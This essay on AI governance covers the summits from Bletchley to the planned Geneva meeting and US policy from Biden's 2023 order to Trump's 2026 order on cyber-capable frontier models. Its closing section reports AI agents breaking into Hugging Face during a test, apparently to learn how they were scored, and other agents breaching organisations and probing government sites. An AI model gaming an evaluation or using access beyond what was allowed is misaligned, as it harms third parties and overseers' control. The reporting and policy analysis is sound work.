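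The summit and the statement disappointed people who cared most about frontier risk. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it thought the text was vague and unambitious. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, complained to Computer Weekly that the text did not build on earlier safety commitments and contained "no tools" to hold companies accountable for harm.

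Abhishek Singh and Henri Verdier, the Indian and French officials who chaired the summit's working group on governance, had taken a deliberately broad approach. In their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, they describe seven months of meetings between 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group sought consensus on subjects ranging from technical standards to ethics guidelines, with safety frameworks as one item among many. Some signatories saw no break with the earlier summits. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* that the Paris statement "builds on" Bletchley and Seoul.

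Bletchley had also arguably focused on the wrong problem. The UN secretary-general told the Paris summit that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" and that most developing countries were "left out in the cold", in remarks published by the United Nations. Countries with no frontier developer and little computing power already face unequal access, while a rogue model in California may seem remote to them. Governments can worry about both problems, but the organisers of a two-day summit have to choose which to prioritise.

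Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, gave Computer Weekly a more practical defence of the Paris summit. He said he had sat through many government events that ended in "statements and handshakes and warm words", and that the ones that mattered produced institutions and money. Paris had produced Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, and a coalition on sustainable AI. His test is a good one, and these two bodies answer the complaint that nothing came of the summit, but they don't answer Amodei's complaint, because neither was set up to deal with frontier risk.

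Vance's speech can't have caused the omissions, because diplomats had already settled the wording. Three days before the summit, EU delegations received the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft nearly identical to the final text.

### New Delhi

India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, the five-day AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the first in the series held in the Global South. The organisers structured it around three "sutras" (People, Planet and Progress) and seven "chakras", or pillars, which ranged from skills and science to energy efficiency. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credited India with broadening the summits' focus from frontier risk to development, though most of that change had already happened in Paris.

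The declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of supporters, is about spreading AI. The governments want affordable computing and connectivity, and they want countries to copy one another's successful uses of AI. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in fewer than 900 words, and in it the governments "take note" of a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful applications, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on training workers.

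In the section headed "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and support a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Officials could add tests for dangerous capabilities to it, but the declaration does not commit them to doing so. The only specific danger from AI that the governments name anywhere in the text is its growing demand for energy and natural resources.

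The New Delhi Declaration had very broad support. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian public broadcaster, reported on 21 February that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed it, and Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations. The ministry's longer list has 90 countries, the European Union and IFAD, a UN fund for farming in poor countries. It includes the United States, China and Britain, and every country that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 summit except Nigeria and Türkiye. Russia and Ukraine endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did Iran and Israel, which suggests that endorsing it required very little of governments.

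The New Delhi declaration was easier for the United States to sign than the Paris statement. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable", both in the title of the Paris statement, are gone, and the signatories promise to respect "national sovereignty". I can't prove that the drafters removed those words to win over Washington. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, already lacks them and is labelled a revised version, so any bargaining over them happened before the delegates arrived.

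The United States signed the New Delhi Declaration but still did not support global governance of AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised oversight at the summit. He offered other countries "sovereign AI capability" built on American technology. He argued that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country, so a government that tries to achieve it first will only fall behind.

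Kratsios is probably right about self-sufficiency. The United States and China together control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. But a country that builds on a foreign supplier's technology can lose access to it. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, said that every government and hospital needed access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Like Kratsios, he was selling an alternative. Bengio, who had no product to sell, shared this concern. He said that countries could rely on a trustworthy partner but should otherwise be preparing a "Plan B", and that he did not want two hegemons each controlling part of the world.

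The summit did produce promises about frontier AI. Leading developers, with some Indian companies, endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which have two parts:

- Companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that officials and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
- They will strengthen the testing of their models in underrepresented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South.

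In Seoul, companies had made a promise about intolerable risk. In New Delhi, the same kind of company was still responsible and the remedy was still voluntary commitments, but these now addressed economic data and language coverage. Both New Delhi commitments are useful, though neither would stop a model's release. Better testing across languages could even make models safer, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language.

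Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, thought it a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less pleased. He told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the declaration.

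Some policymakers said the New Delhi summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology over two years. The largest pledges cover much longer periods, with Reliance Industries promising $110 billion over seven years and the Adani Group $100 billion by 2035. The figures therefore cannot simply be added together.

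### Counting the words

The table compares how often seven terms occur per 1,000 words in the four main declarations, with the number of occurrences in brackets. For example, "risk" occurs 18 times in the roughly 1,135 words of the Bletchley Declaration, or 15.9 times per 1,000 words. The count leaves out titles, headings, footnotes and lists of signatories. It includes "risks" and "risk-based" under "risk", but not "secure" or "cybersecurity" under "security".

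| Term | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 13.2 (15) | 17.6 (12) | 7.6 (6) | 0 |
| Risk | 15.9 (18) | 5.9 (4) | 1.3 (1) | 0 |
| Catastrophic | 0.9 (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 0.9 (1) | 0 | 0 | 2.2 (2) |
| Innovation | 1.8 (2) | 4.4 (3) | 3.8 (3) | 3.4 (3) |
| Inclusive | 5.3 (6) | 2.9 (2) | 5.0 (4) | 0 |
| Sustainable | 2.6 (3) | 4.4 (3) | 6.3 (5) | 0 |
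| Length in words | about 1,135 | about 680 | about 790 | about 890 |

Use of the word "risk" had already fallen by almost two-thirds in Seoul, before Trump's return, and the word does not appear in the New Delhi text. "Safety" stayed common for longer. The rate of "innovation" rose between Bletchley and Seoul and then fell slightly, so it did not replace either word. The newer words are about getting AI to people. "Access" and "adoption" each appear six times in the New Delhi text and never in the Bletchley one.

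The counts are small enough for a single word to change them. Canadian officials spelled out "Sustainable Development Goals" in their copy of the Paris statement where the French had used the abbreviation, which would raise the count for "sustainable" from five to six. The Bletchley text uses "security" once, in "food security". Its signatories were very worried about cybersecurity, but the count excludes that word, so the table makes the New Delhi text look more concerned with security than it is. In the Paris text, three of the six uses of "safe" or "safety" are items in long lists, and a fourth is in the name of the Bletchley summit. CSIS exaggerated only slightly when it said that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

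The choice of text matters even more. The table uses the leaders' declaration from Seoul, which contains "risk" four times. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), from the ministers' meeting the next day, contains it 22 times and is a little over twice as long. Using that statement instead would show a much smaller drop after Bletchley.

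The table also doesn't show why the decline happened. Each summit had a different host, and the host chooses the subject. The number of signatories also changed, from 29 to 11 to about 60 to 92, and a larger group may agree only on milder language. Governments can also stop mentioning a risk in declarations while they keep testing for it at home, as the United States and Britain both did.

### Geneva in 2027

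Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. President Guy Parmelin announced the summit in New Delhi and said it would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules. He also said smaller nations should "organise" so that a few major powers did not govern AI alone, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

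By August the official agenda had become less pointed. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announces the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" returns, but it describes how people use AI, which fits the view of AI as a product better than the view of AI as an agent. International law is not one of the two priorities. The government put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, in charge of preparations and estimated that the main event would cost about six million Swiss francs. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the following summit in 2028.

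## What did the United States end and keep in 2025?

Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI three weeks before JD Vance's speech in Paris, which made it sound as if the United States had given up on AI safety altogether. But a good deal of what Biden's officials had built did not depend on that order, and Trump's advisers kept some of it because it suited them, though they gave new reasons for it.

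### The companies' promises of 2023

Biden's government started with promises from seven companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection). The White House announced on 21 July 2023 that they had agreed to a set of safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. The companies would pay people to attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and work towards sharing what they learned with governments. They would guard unreleased model weights against theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-made pictures and sound. They also promised to publish reports on their models, research bias and privacy, and work on problems such as cancer.

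The red-teamers were to test whether a model was biased, could help with weapons, or could "self-replicate". So three months before the Bletchley summit, an American list of AI risks already included a form of loss of control alongside bias.

In the July text, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, including GPT-4, so a company could release a model as strong as GPT-4 without running the promised tests. Eight more companies signed in September, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. This was an improvement because it covered each new flagship, although the company still judged what "more powerful" meant.

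Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and used what each company had published by the end of 2024 to answer them. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

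Those numbers measure disclosure more than conduct. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, and a careful company has reasons not to publish how it guards its weights. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. But this limitation also reflects Wang and colleagues' main complaint, which is that the White House collected the promises without setting up any way to check them.

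The companies meant the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The promises remained intact on paper through 2025 because Congress passed no such law and, as Wang and colleagues point out, the end of Biden's order did not undo them.

### What Biden ordered

Biden signed the 36-page *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Its first paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation as possible harms, then lost jobs and weaker competition, and last, risks to national security.

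He set out eight principles. The first was that AI must be safe and secure, and another promoted innovation and competition. He wrote that employers should not use AI to worsen jobs or watch workers excessively, and that workers should have a say, including through collective bargaining. He said his administration would not tolerate AI that deepened discrimination in hiring, housing or health care. He also wanted agencies to manage the risks of the AI they used and to recruit people who understood it. The remaining principles covered consumers, privacy and American leadership abroad.

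Biden's 2023 executive order gave more attention to present harms than the Bletchley summit, which critics said had neglected them. The order covered public-interest concerns as much as frontier risks, and this later made it an easy target for opponents who disliked the civil rights passages and had no strong view on testing.

For frontier models Biden reached for the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Trump had used it during the pandemic to control exports of medical goods and increase the production of critical supplies, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023). One of its clauses allows the government to demand information from companies. Biden told the commerce secretary to use it on any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general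 model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. He gave these examples of what such a model might do:

- make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

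The last example fits the agent view of AI, although Biden placed it in an order that mostly treats AI as a product.

Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training and the weights against attack, and the results of red-team tests. Until officials wrote testing guidance, the results had to cover biological weapons, software flaws, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

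Biden's order left much of the July list of commitments voluntary, so Roll Call overstated its effect in writing that it "codifies" them. The order made companies report their test results, but the reporting clause doesn't clearly require them to run tests, and it gave officials no power to stop a release.

### What the threshold would have caught

Until the Commerce Department chose its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing one by the other shows how long such a cluster would need to reach the line:

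10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of it, the run would take about 29 days. The cluster would need roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, since each performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words in the training text). The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was one of the biggest models of that year. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or around 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is a little over a third of the threshold, so the model would not have triggered the duty.

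Commerce officials came to much the same conclusion. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), they wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use" and estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the limits for models and clusters. Biden had evidently aimed at the next generation of models. That is defensible, because the duty also covered planned training, but officials would learn little from it about the models people were already using. By outside estimates, Grok 3 was among the first models over the threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order.

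For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³ operations. The same cluster at full speed would pass it in 17 minutes. Biden didn't explain the difference, but presumably a biological model could become dangerous with far less computing power than a chatbot would.

### A duty that stayed half-built

In January 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that agencies had completed every task the order required within 90 days. It also said that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" their safety test results.

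This was true in a narrow sense, because three days earlier Commerce had sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, such models. A standing duty to report needed a regulation, which Commerce did not propose until September 2024. Under the proposal, a company would tell the department every quarter about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it planned for the next six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions, and the department would keep the answers confidential. Commerce left models trained on biological data for a separate survey.

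Commerce estimated that the reporting would take the new respondents 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. The estimate is the government's own and leaves out indirect risks, such as secrets leaking or the reporting leading to stricter rules. Even so, the reporting duty is a poor example of a rule that holds an industry back. Order 14110's provisions for the wider economy are a better place to look for evidence that it burdened companies.

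Commerce also had to explain how safety tests related to a law about defence production. It argued that American forces and their suppliers would need these models, that unreliable models could cause accidents, and that the government must therefore know how companies had tested them. Another reason for collecting the information was to decide whether to "stimulate development". The duty had begun with fears of bioweapons and deceptive machines, but because it relied on this statute, it became a study of the defence industry.

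In mid-November 2024, after Trump had won the election, Commerce had still not finished the rule, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws.

### Two orders, three days apart

Trump used two orders to replace Biden's Executive Order 14110, though many accounts mention only one. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he signed the first, Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) contains the text and a letter of 17 March in which Trump told the speaker of the House that this order had revoked 14110.

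Biden's AI order is item (ggg) on Trump's list of revoked orders, between one on Covid vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump justified the whole list by citing diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". He mentioned AI only in the title of Biden's order.

Trump gave his reasons on AI three days later in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). The confusion probably comes from the opening section, where he writes that "this order revokes certain existing AI policies". But he had already revoked Executive Order 14110, and further down he refers to it as "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

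Order 14148 revoked Biden's instructions immediately. Order 14179 set a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. It also began a slower review of what agencies had done under the old instructions. Three presidential advisers were to identify any action that might conflict with the new policy, and agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind it where the law allowed. Actions the advisers did not identify stayed in place. Trump gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan and gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

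The new order is about two pages long. It never uses the word "risk", and it uses "safe" only in citing the title of Biden's order. Trump does name a danger, "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" in AI systems, and he returned to it in July.

### What ended, what was done and what survived

Revoking Biden's AI order could not undo some tasks that officials had already finished. For example, nine agencies had sent the Department of Homeland Security their assessments of how AI might endanger services such as the electric grid. Other work, such as hiring AI specialists, used personnel powers that remained in force without the order.

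The government kept the legal power behind the reporting duty after the duty ended. The Commerce Department had said it could survey companies under a 2012 order that delegated the president's defence-production powers to departments. That order is not among the 78 presidential actions Trump revoked, so he or a later president could send out the same questionnaire without asking Congress.

Biden had also told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train powerful models on their machines. He relied on emergency powers invoked in response to cyberattacks and built partly on an order Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. In his letter to the speaker, Trump wrote that the underlying emergency "remains in effect".

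The budget office replaced the two memoranda in April 2025. The new versions dropped most of the language on equity but kept a chief AI officer in each agency. They still required testing and an impact assessment before an agency uses AI for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The rules on the government's own use of AI survived better than any other part of Biden's programme that dealt with everyday harm. Biden's principles lapsed for private employers and landlords, though neither of Trump's January orders changed the laws against discrimination.

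| Part of Biden's programme | Position when he left office | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | 16 signatories, no checks | Still standing on paper |
| Reports on large training runs | One mandatory survey, January 2024 | Duty ended, power to survey remained |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed in September 2024 | Lost the order it was meant to carry out |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Draft rule | Instruction ended, emergency powers remained |
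| Risk assessments for infrastructure | First round complete | Duty to repeat them each year ended |
| Computing for researchers | Pilot running | Continued |
| Rules for agencies' own AI | Two memoranda in force | Rewritten, with many safeguards kept |
| Principles on labour and civil rights | In force as guidance to agencies | Ended, though the statutes remained |
| AI Safety Institute | Testing models by agreement with companies | Renamed, with a new remit |

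In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for access to American AI technology. Trump's Commerce Department separately announced in May that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule burdened businesses and offended dozens of countries placed in the second tier. In the same announcement, it tightened export controls on semiconductors, so both administrations wanted to keep an advantage in chips but disagreed about how to do it.

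### From safety institute to standards centre

The US AI Safety Institute survived because Biden had not created it by executive order. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), four months after Britain renamed its own. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

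This charge was strange because the institute had no power to regulate anyone. It tested models when companies let it, and CAISI would do the same through voluntary agreements.

The statement gives CAISI six tasks, four of which involve evaluating AI systems, and uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. CAISI would test models for capabilities that threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden back doors in foreign models, and work with the defence and intelligence agencies on evaluation methods. It would also help industry write voluntary standards and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

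Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, but said that guidance and testing would continue. Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI, called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao's *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (2025) described a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

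I think MacKenzie's account better describes the centre's work, and Carvao's its purpose. Most of the centre's remit is evaluation, which would be unlikely for a body that put speed above everything. But Lutnick had narrowed the list of harms to those a hostile person or state might cause. He had also added a diplomatic job that is hard to reconcile with testing, because an institute that finds a dangerous capability in an American model gives foreign governments a reason to regulate it. The word "demonstrable" also gave officials grounds to leave loss of control for later. Testers can show that a model helps with a cyberattack, but in 2025 nobody could demonstrate a serious loss of control outside an artificial experiment.

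The testing continued on both American and Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found the Chinese company DeepSeek's models weaker than the best American ones and much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. The same month, OpenAI said it had fixed two security flaws that CAISI's testers had found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer.

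### The action plan of July 2025

The plan Trump had asked for in January came out in July as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. His advisers wanted agencies to find and repeal rules that slow AI down, and they proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. They also wanted faster permits for data centres and power supplies. Abroad, they wanted allies to buy American technology, China to get fewer advanced chips, and American diplomats to resist Chinese influence in standards bodies. They told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk.

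Yet the same advisers wrote that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks to national security, through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They wanted CAISI to evaluate frontier models for these risks together with the companies that build them. Officials under Biden had worried about nearly the same risks, but Biden had tried to make companies report, while the plan relied on partnership.

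The plan also has a section on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, and control, which here means keeping a system within the limits its operators set. The advisers acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and they proposed a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They argued that an unpredictable system is hard to use in defence or anywhere else where lives are at stake.

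Researchers who fear loss of control want much the same experiments, since a method that reveals why a model chose a target might also reveal that it is deceiving its operators. But the stated reason can affect how long testing continues. If the purpose is reliable equipment, the work can stop once the military trusts the product. Someone worried about deception would keep testing, because a deceptive model would be trying to earn that trust. Biden's Commerce Department also gave reliable equipment as its reason in 2024, although its lawyers may have had little choice.

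The plan is also weaker than an order because it recommends actions to agencies without funding those actions or binding any company. Its passages on frontier risk are good evidence that officials in the Trump administration were still considering the subject while the vice-president was mocking it in public. But they are a poor guide to how much testing would follow, and a more formal arrangement came only with the order of June 2026.

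### "Woke AI" and the states

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on the day the plan came out. He objected that developers build ideology into their models, which then give false or distorted answers. He cited image generators that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and called diversity, equity and inclusion the most harmful such ideology. He ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Contracts would require vendors to pay for removing models that broke these terms.

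Of the five frames, this comes nearest to product-and-content, because it holds the provider responsible for what its service produces. That is unusual for an administration that wanted developers left alone. Trump partly avoided the contradiction by limiting the order to what the government buys, and a customer may reasonably ask for accurate answers. Deciding who judges neutrality is difficult. A company that sells everyone the same model also has a commercial reason to adjust it for all its users once its largest customer objects. Biden had also worried about bias, but he meant systems that treat people unfairly, while Trump meant the corrections developers had made to prevent that unfairness.

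In December 2025 Trump issued an order opposing state AI laws. State legislatures had written their own laws because Congress had done little on AI, and in July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to restrict them. Trump argued that fifty different sets of rules would hurt start-ups most, and that some states were in effect regulating companies beyond their borders. As an example of a bad law, he cited Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false answers.

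In Paris, Vance had made much the same point about European rules. The argument is somewhat persuasive for laws on ordinary uses of AI, which affect thousands of small firms, but much less so for laws on frontier models. A patchwork of state laws is a reason to have one national rule, but that rule could be strict or lenient, and Trump wanted a lenient one.

Because a president cannot repeal state laws, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state rules, except those on child safety and on the states' own purchases of AI.

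## Why did Washington return to frontier models in 2026?

In April 2026, four months after Trump moved against the states' AI laws, the American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. It considered the model too risky for general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By early June Trump had signed an order on examining such models before release.

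This skill helps both attackers and defenders. Someone who finds a flaw in a bank's software can repair it or use it to break in. An attacker needs only one flaw that the bank has missed, so the bank has to repair them all, and repairs take time to write, test and install. A limited release gives defenders a head start. But Anthropic had chosen to limit the release, and no federal law required the next company to do the same.

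Mythos also posed a kind of risk that the administration already took seriously, even though it distrusted talk of catastrophe. In 2025, Howard Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and had put cybersecurity first. Mythos could find flaws in real software, which made the risk easy to demonstrate, so officials could act on it without changing their minds about loss of control.

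The evidence that Mythos caused the order is good but circumstantial. Order 14409 names no model or company, but it measures models by their cyber capability, assumes that developers release them in stages, and gives selected partners early access, which is close to what Anthropic had done in April.

### The cancelled signing

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration allows a medicine to go on sale only after its maker has shown that it is safe and that it works. A similar rule for AI would prevent a company from releasing a model without the government's approval. The White House's draft order in May expressly ruled out such a licence, so the officials either meant the comparison loosely or had already lost the argument for licensing.

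Trump was due to sign the draft in late May and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office. He cancelled the signing after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI czar, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

The draft gave nobody the power to block a release, so the objection makes more sense as a fear of what a voluntary scheme might become. A company that sells to the government, or hopes to, may find it hard to refuse a request from the National Security Agency (NSA), and a later president could make such requests compulsory once the scheme is in place.

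On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical text without a livestream or public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The one substantive change Lennett identifies is that the final order lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, down from 90 in the draft.

The cut matters less than it seems, because the figure is a maximum and a company could offer a week under either version. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A full 90 days would therefore have delayed access for the banks and hospitals that needed the model to check their own systems. But government testers now have at most a month for work that may take longer.

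### What the June order set up

Under the White House order, a company that chose to take part would go through four steps.

1. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA, its cybersecurity agency) develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies.
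3. The developer gives the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

The order does not specify what officials should do if a model turns out to be extremely dangerous. They could warn the developer, repair government systems and ask for a delay, but they could not require one under this order because it creates no compulsory licence, preclearance or permit.

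Much of the rest of the order concerns fixing software flaws. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm what they found and distribute the fixes. Without coordination, many teams using similar models would find the same flaws and send duplicate reports to the same overworked programmers. Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Officials might therefore help a bank use the kind of model they had just classed as a security concern, which is consistent because the bank needs the same skill as its attacker. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as framing AI as both a strategic asset and a new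 means of attack.

The order gives the central decision to an intelligence agency. It does not mention CAISI, which had tested frontier models under two administrations, and it gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, only a consulting role. It also defines the danger more narrowly than Trump's own 2025 action plan, which had included biological and chemical weapons. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that helped someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as covered.

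Critics attacked the order from opposite sides. Bernie Sanders called it voluntary and said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had praised JD Vance's speech in Paris, saw the order as a win for "the military-industrial complex" and called the voluntarism a fiction. He feared that such an open-ended order would give officials influence over other uses of AI, including content. Both men could be right, because a scheme with little legal force can still be strong in practice. A company's refusal to take part would be the best test of Thierer's claim, particularly if the company then lost government business.

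The benchmark and the voluntary framework were due on 1 August. It is unclear whether the agencies finished on time, partly because Trump had ordered a classified benchmark and had not told them to publish the framework. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that on 23 September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council about American work on testing models, coordinating cyber defence and prosecuting harmful uses. Those are the main parts of the June order. His account suggests that the work was under way, but it doesn't establish that any company had handed over a model under the new terms.

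### Agents in other people's systems

The June order directed prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. Over the summer, companies disclosed break-ins that AI had carried out without anyone instructing it to.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September the Associated Press reported that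 OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

The companies were at fault, as the product view holds, because they built unsafe tests and didn't watch them closely enough. But that view is incomplete, because the agents at Hugging Face also pursued a good score in a way nobody had approved, much like the agent in the coin experiment that kept going to the old spot. Criminal law doesn't suit such a case well, since the main American statute on computer crime mostly requires that somebody meant to gain access. The incidents were still smaller than the loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe, and they happened in tests, some of which asked models to hack.

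Officials described the problem mildly. The agreement that Trump and six companies signed in September described it as models entering technical systems "in unintended ways". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, summed up the national security discussion at the White House by saying that American leadership in AI mattered most (DNA India, *Trump renames AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). None of these remarks suggests that the government thought it might lose control of the technology.

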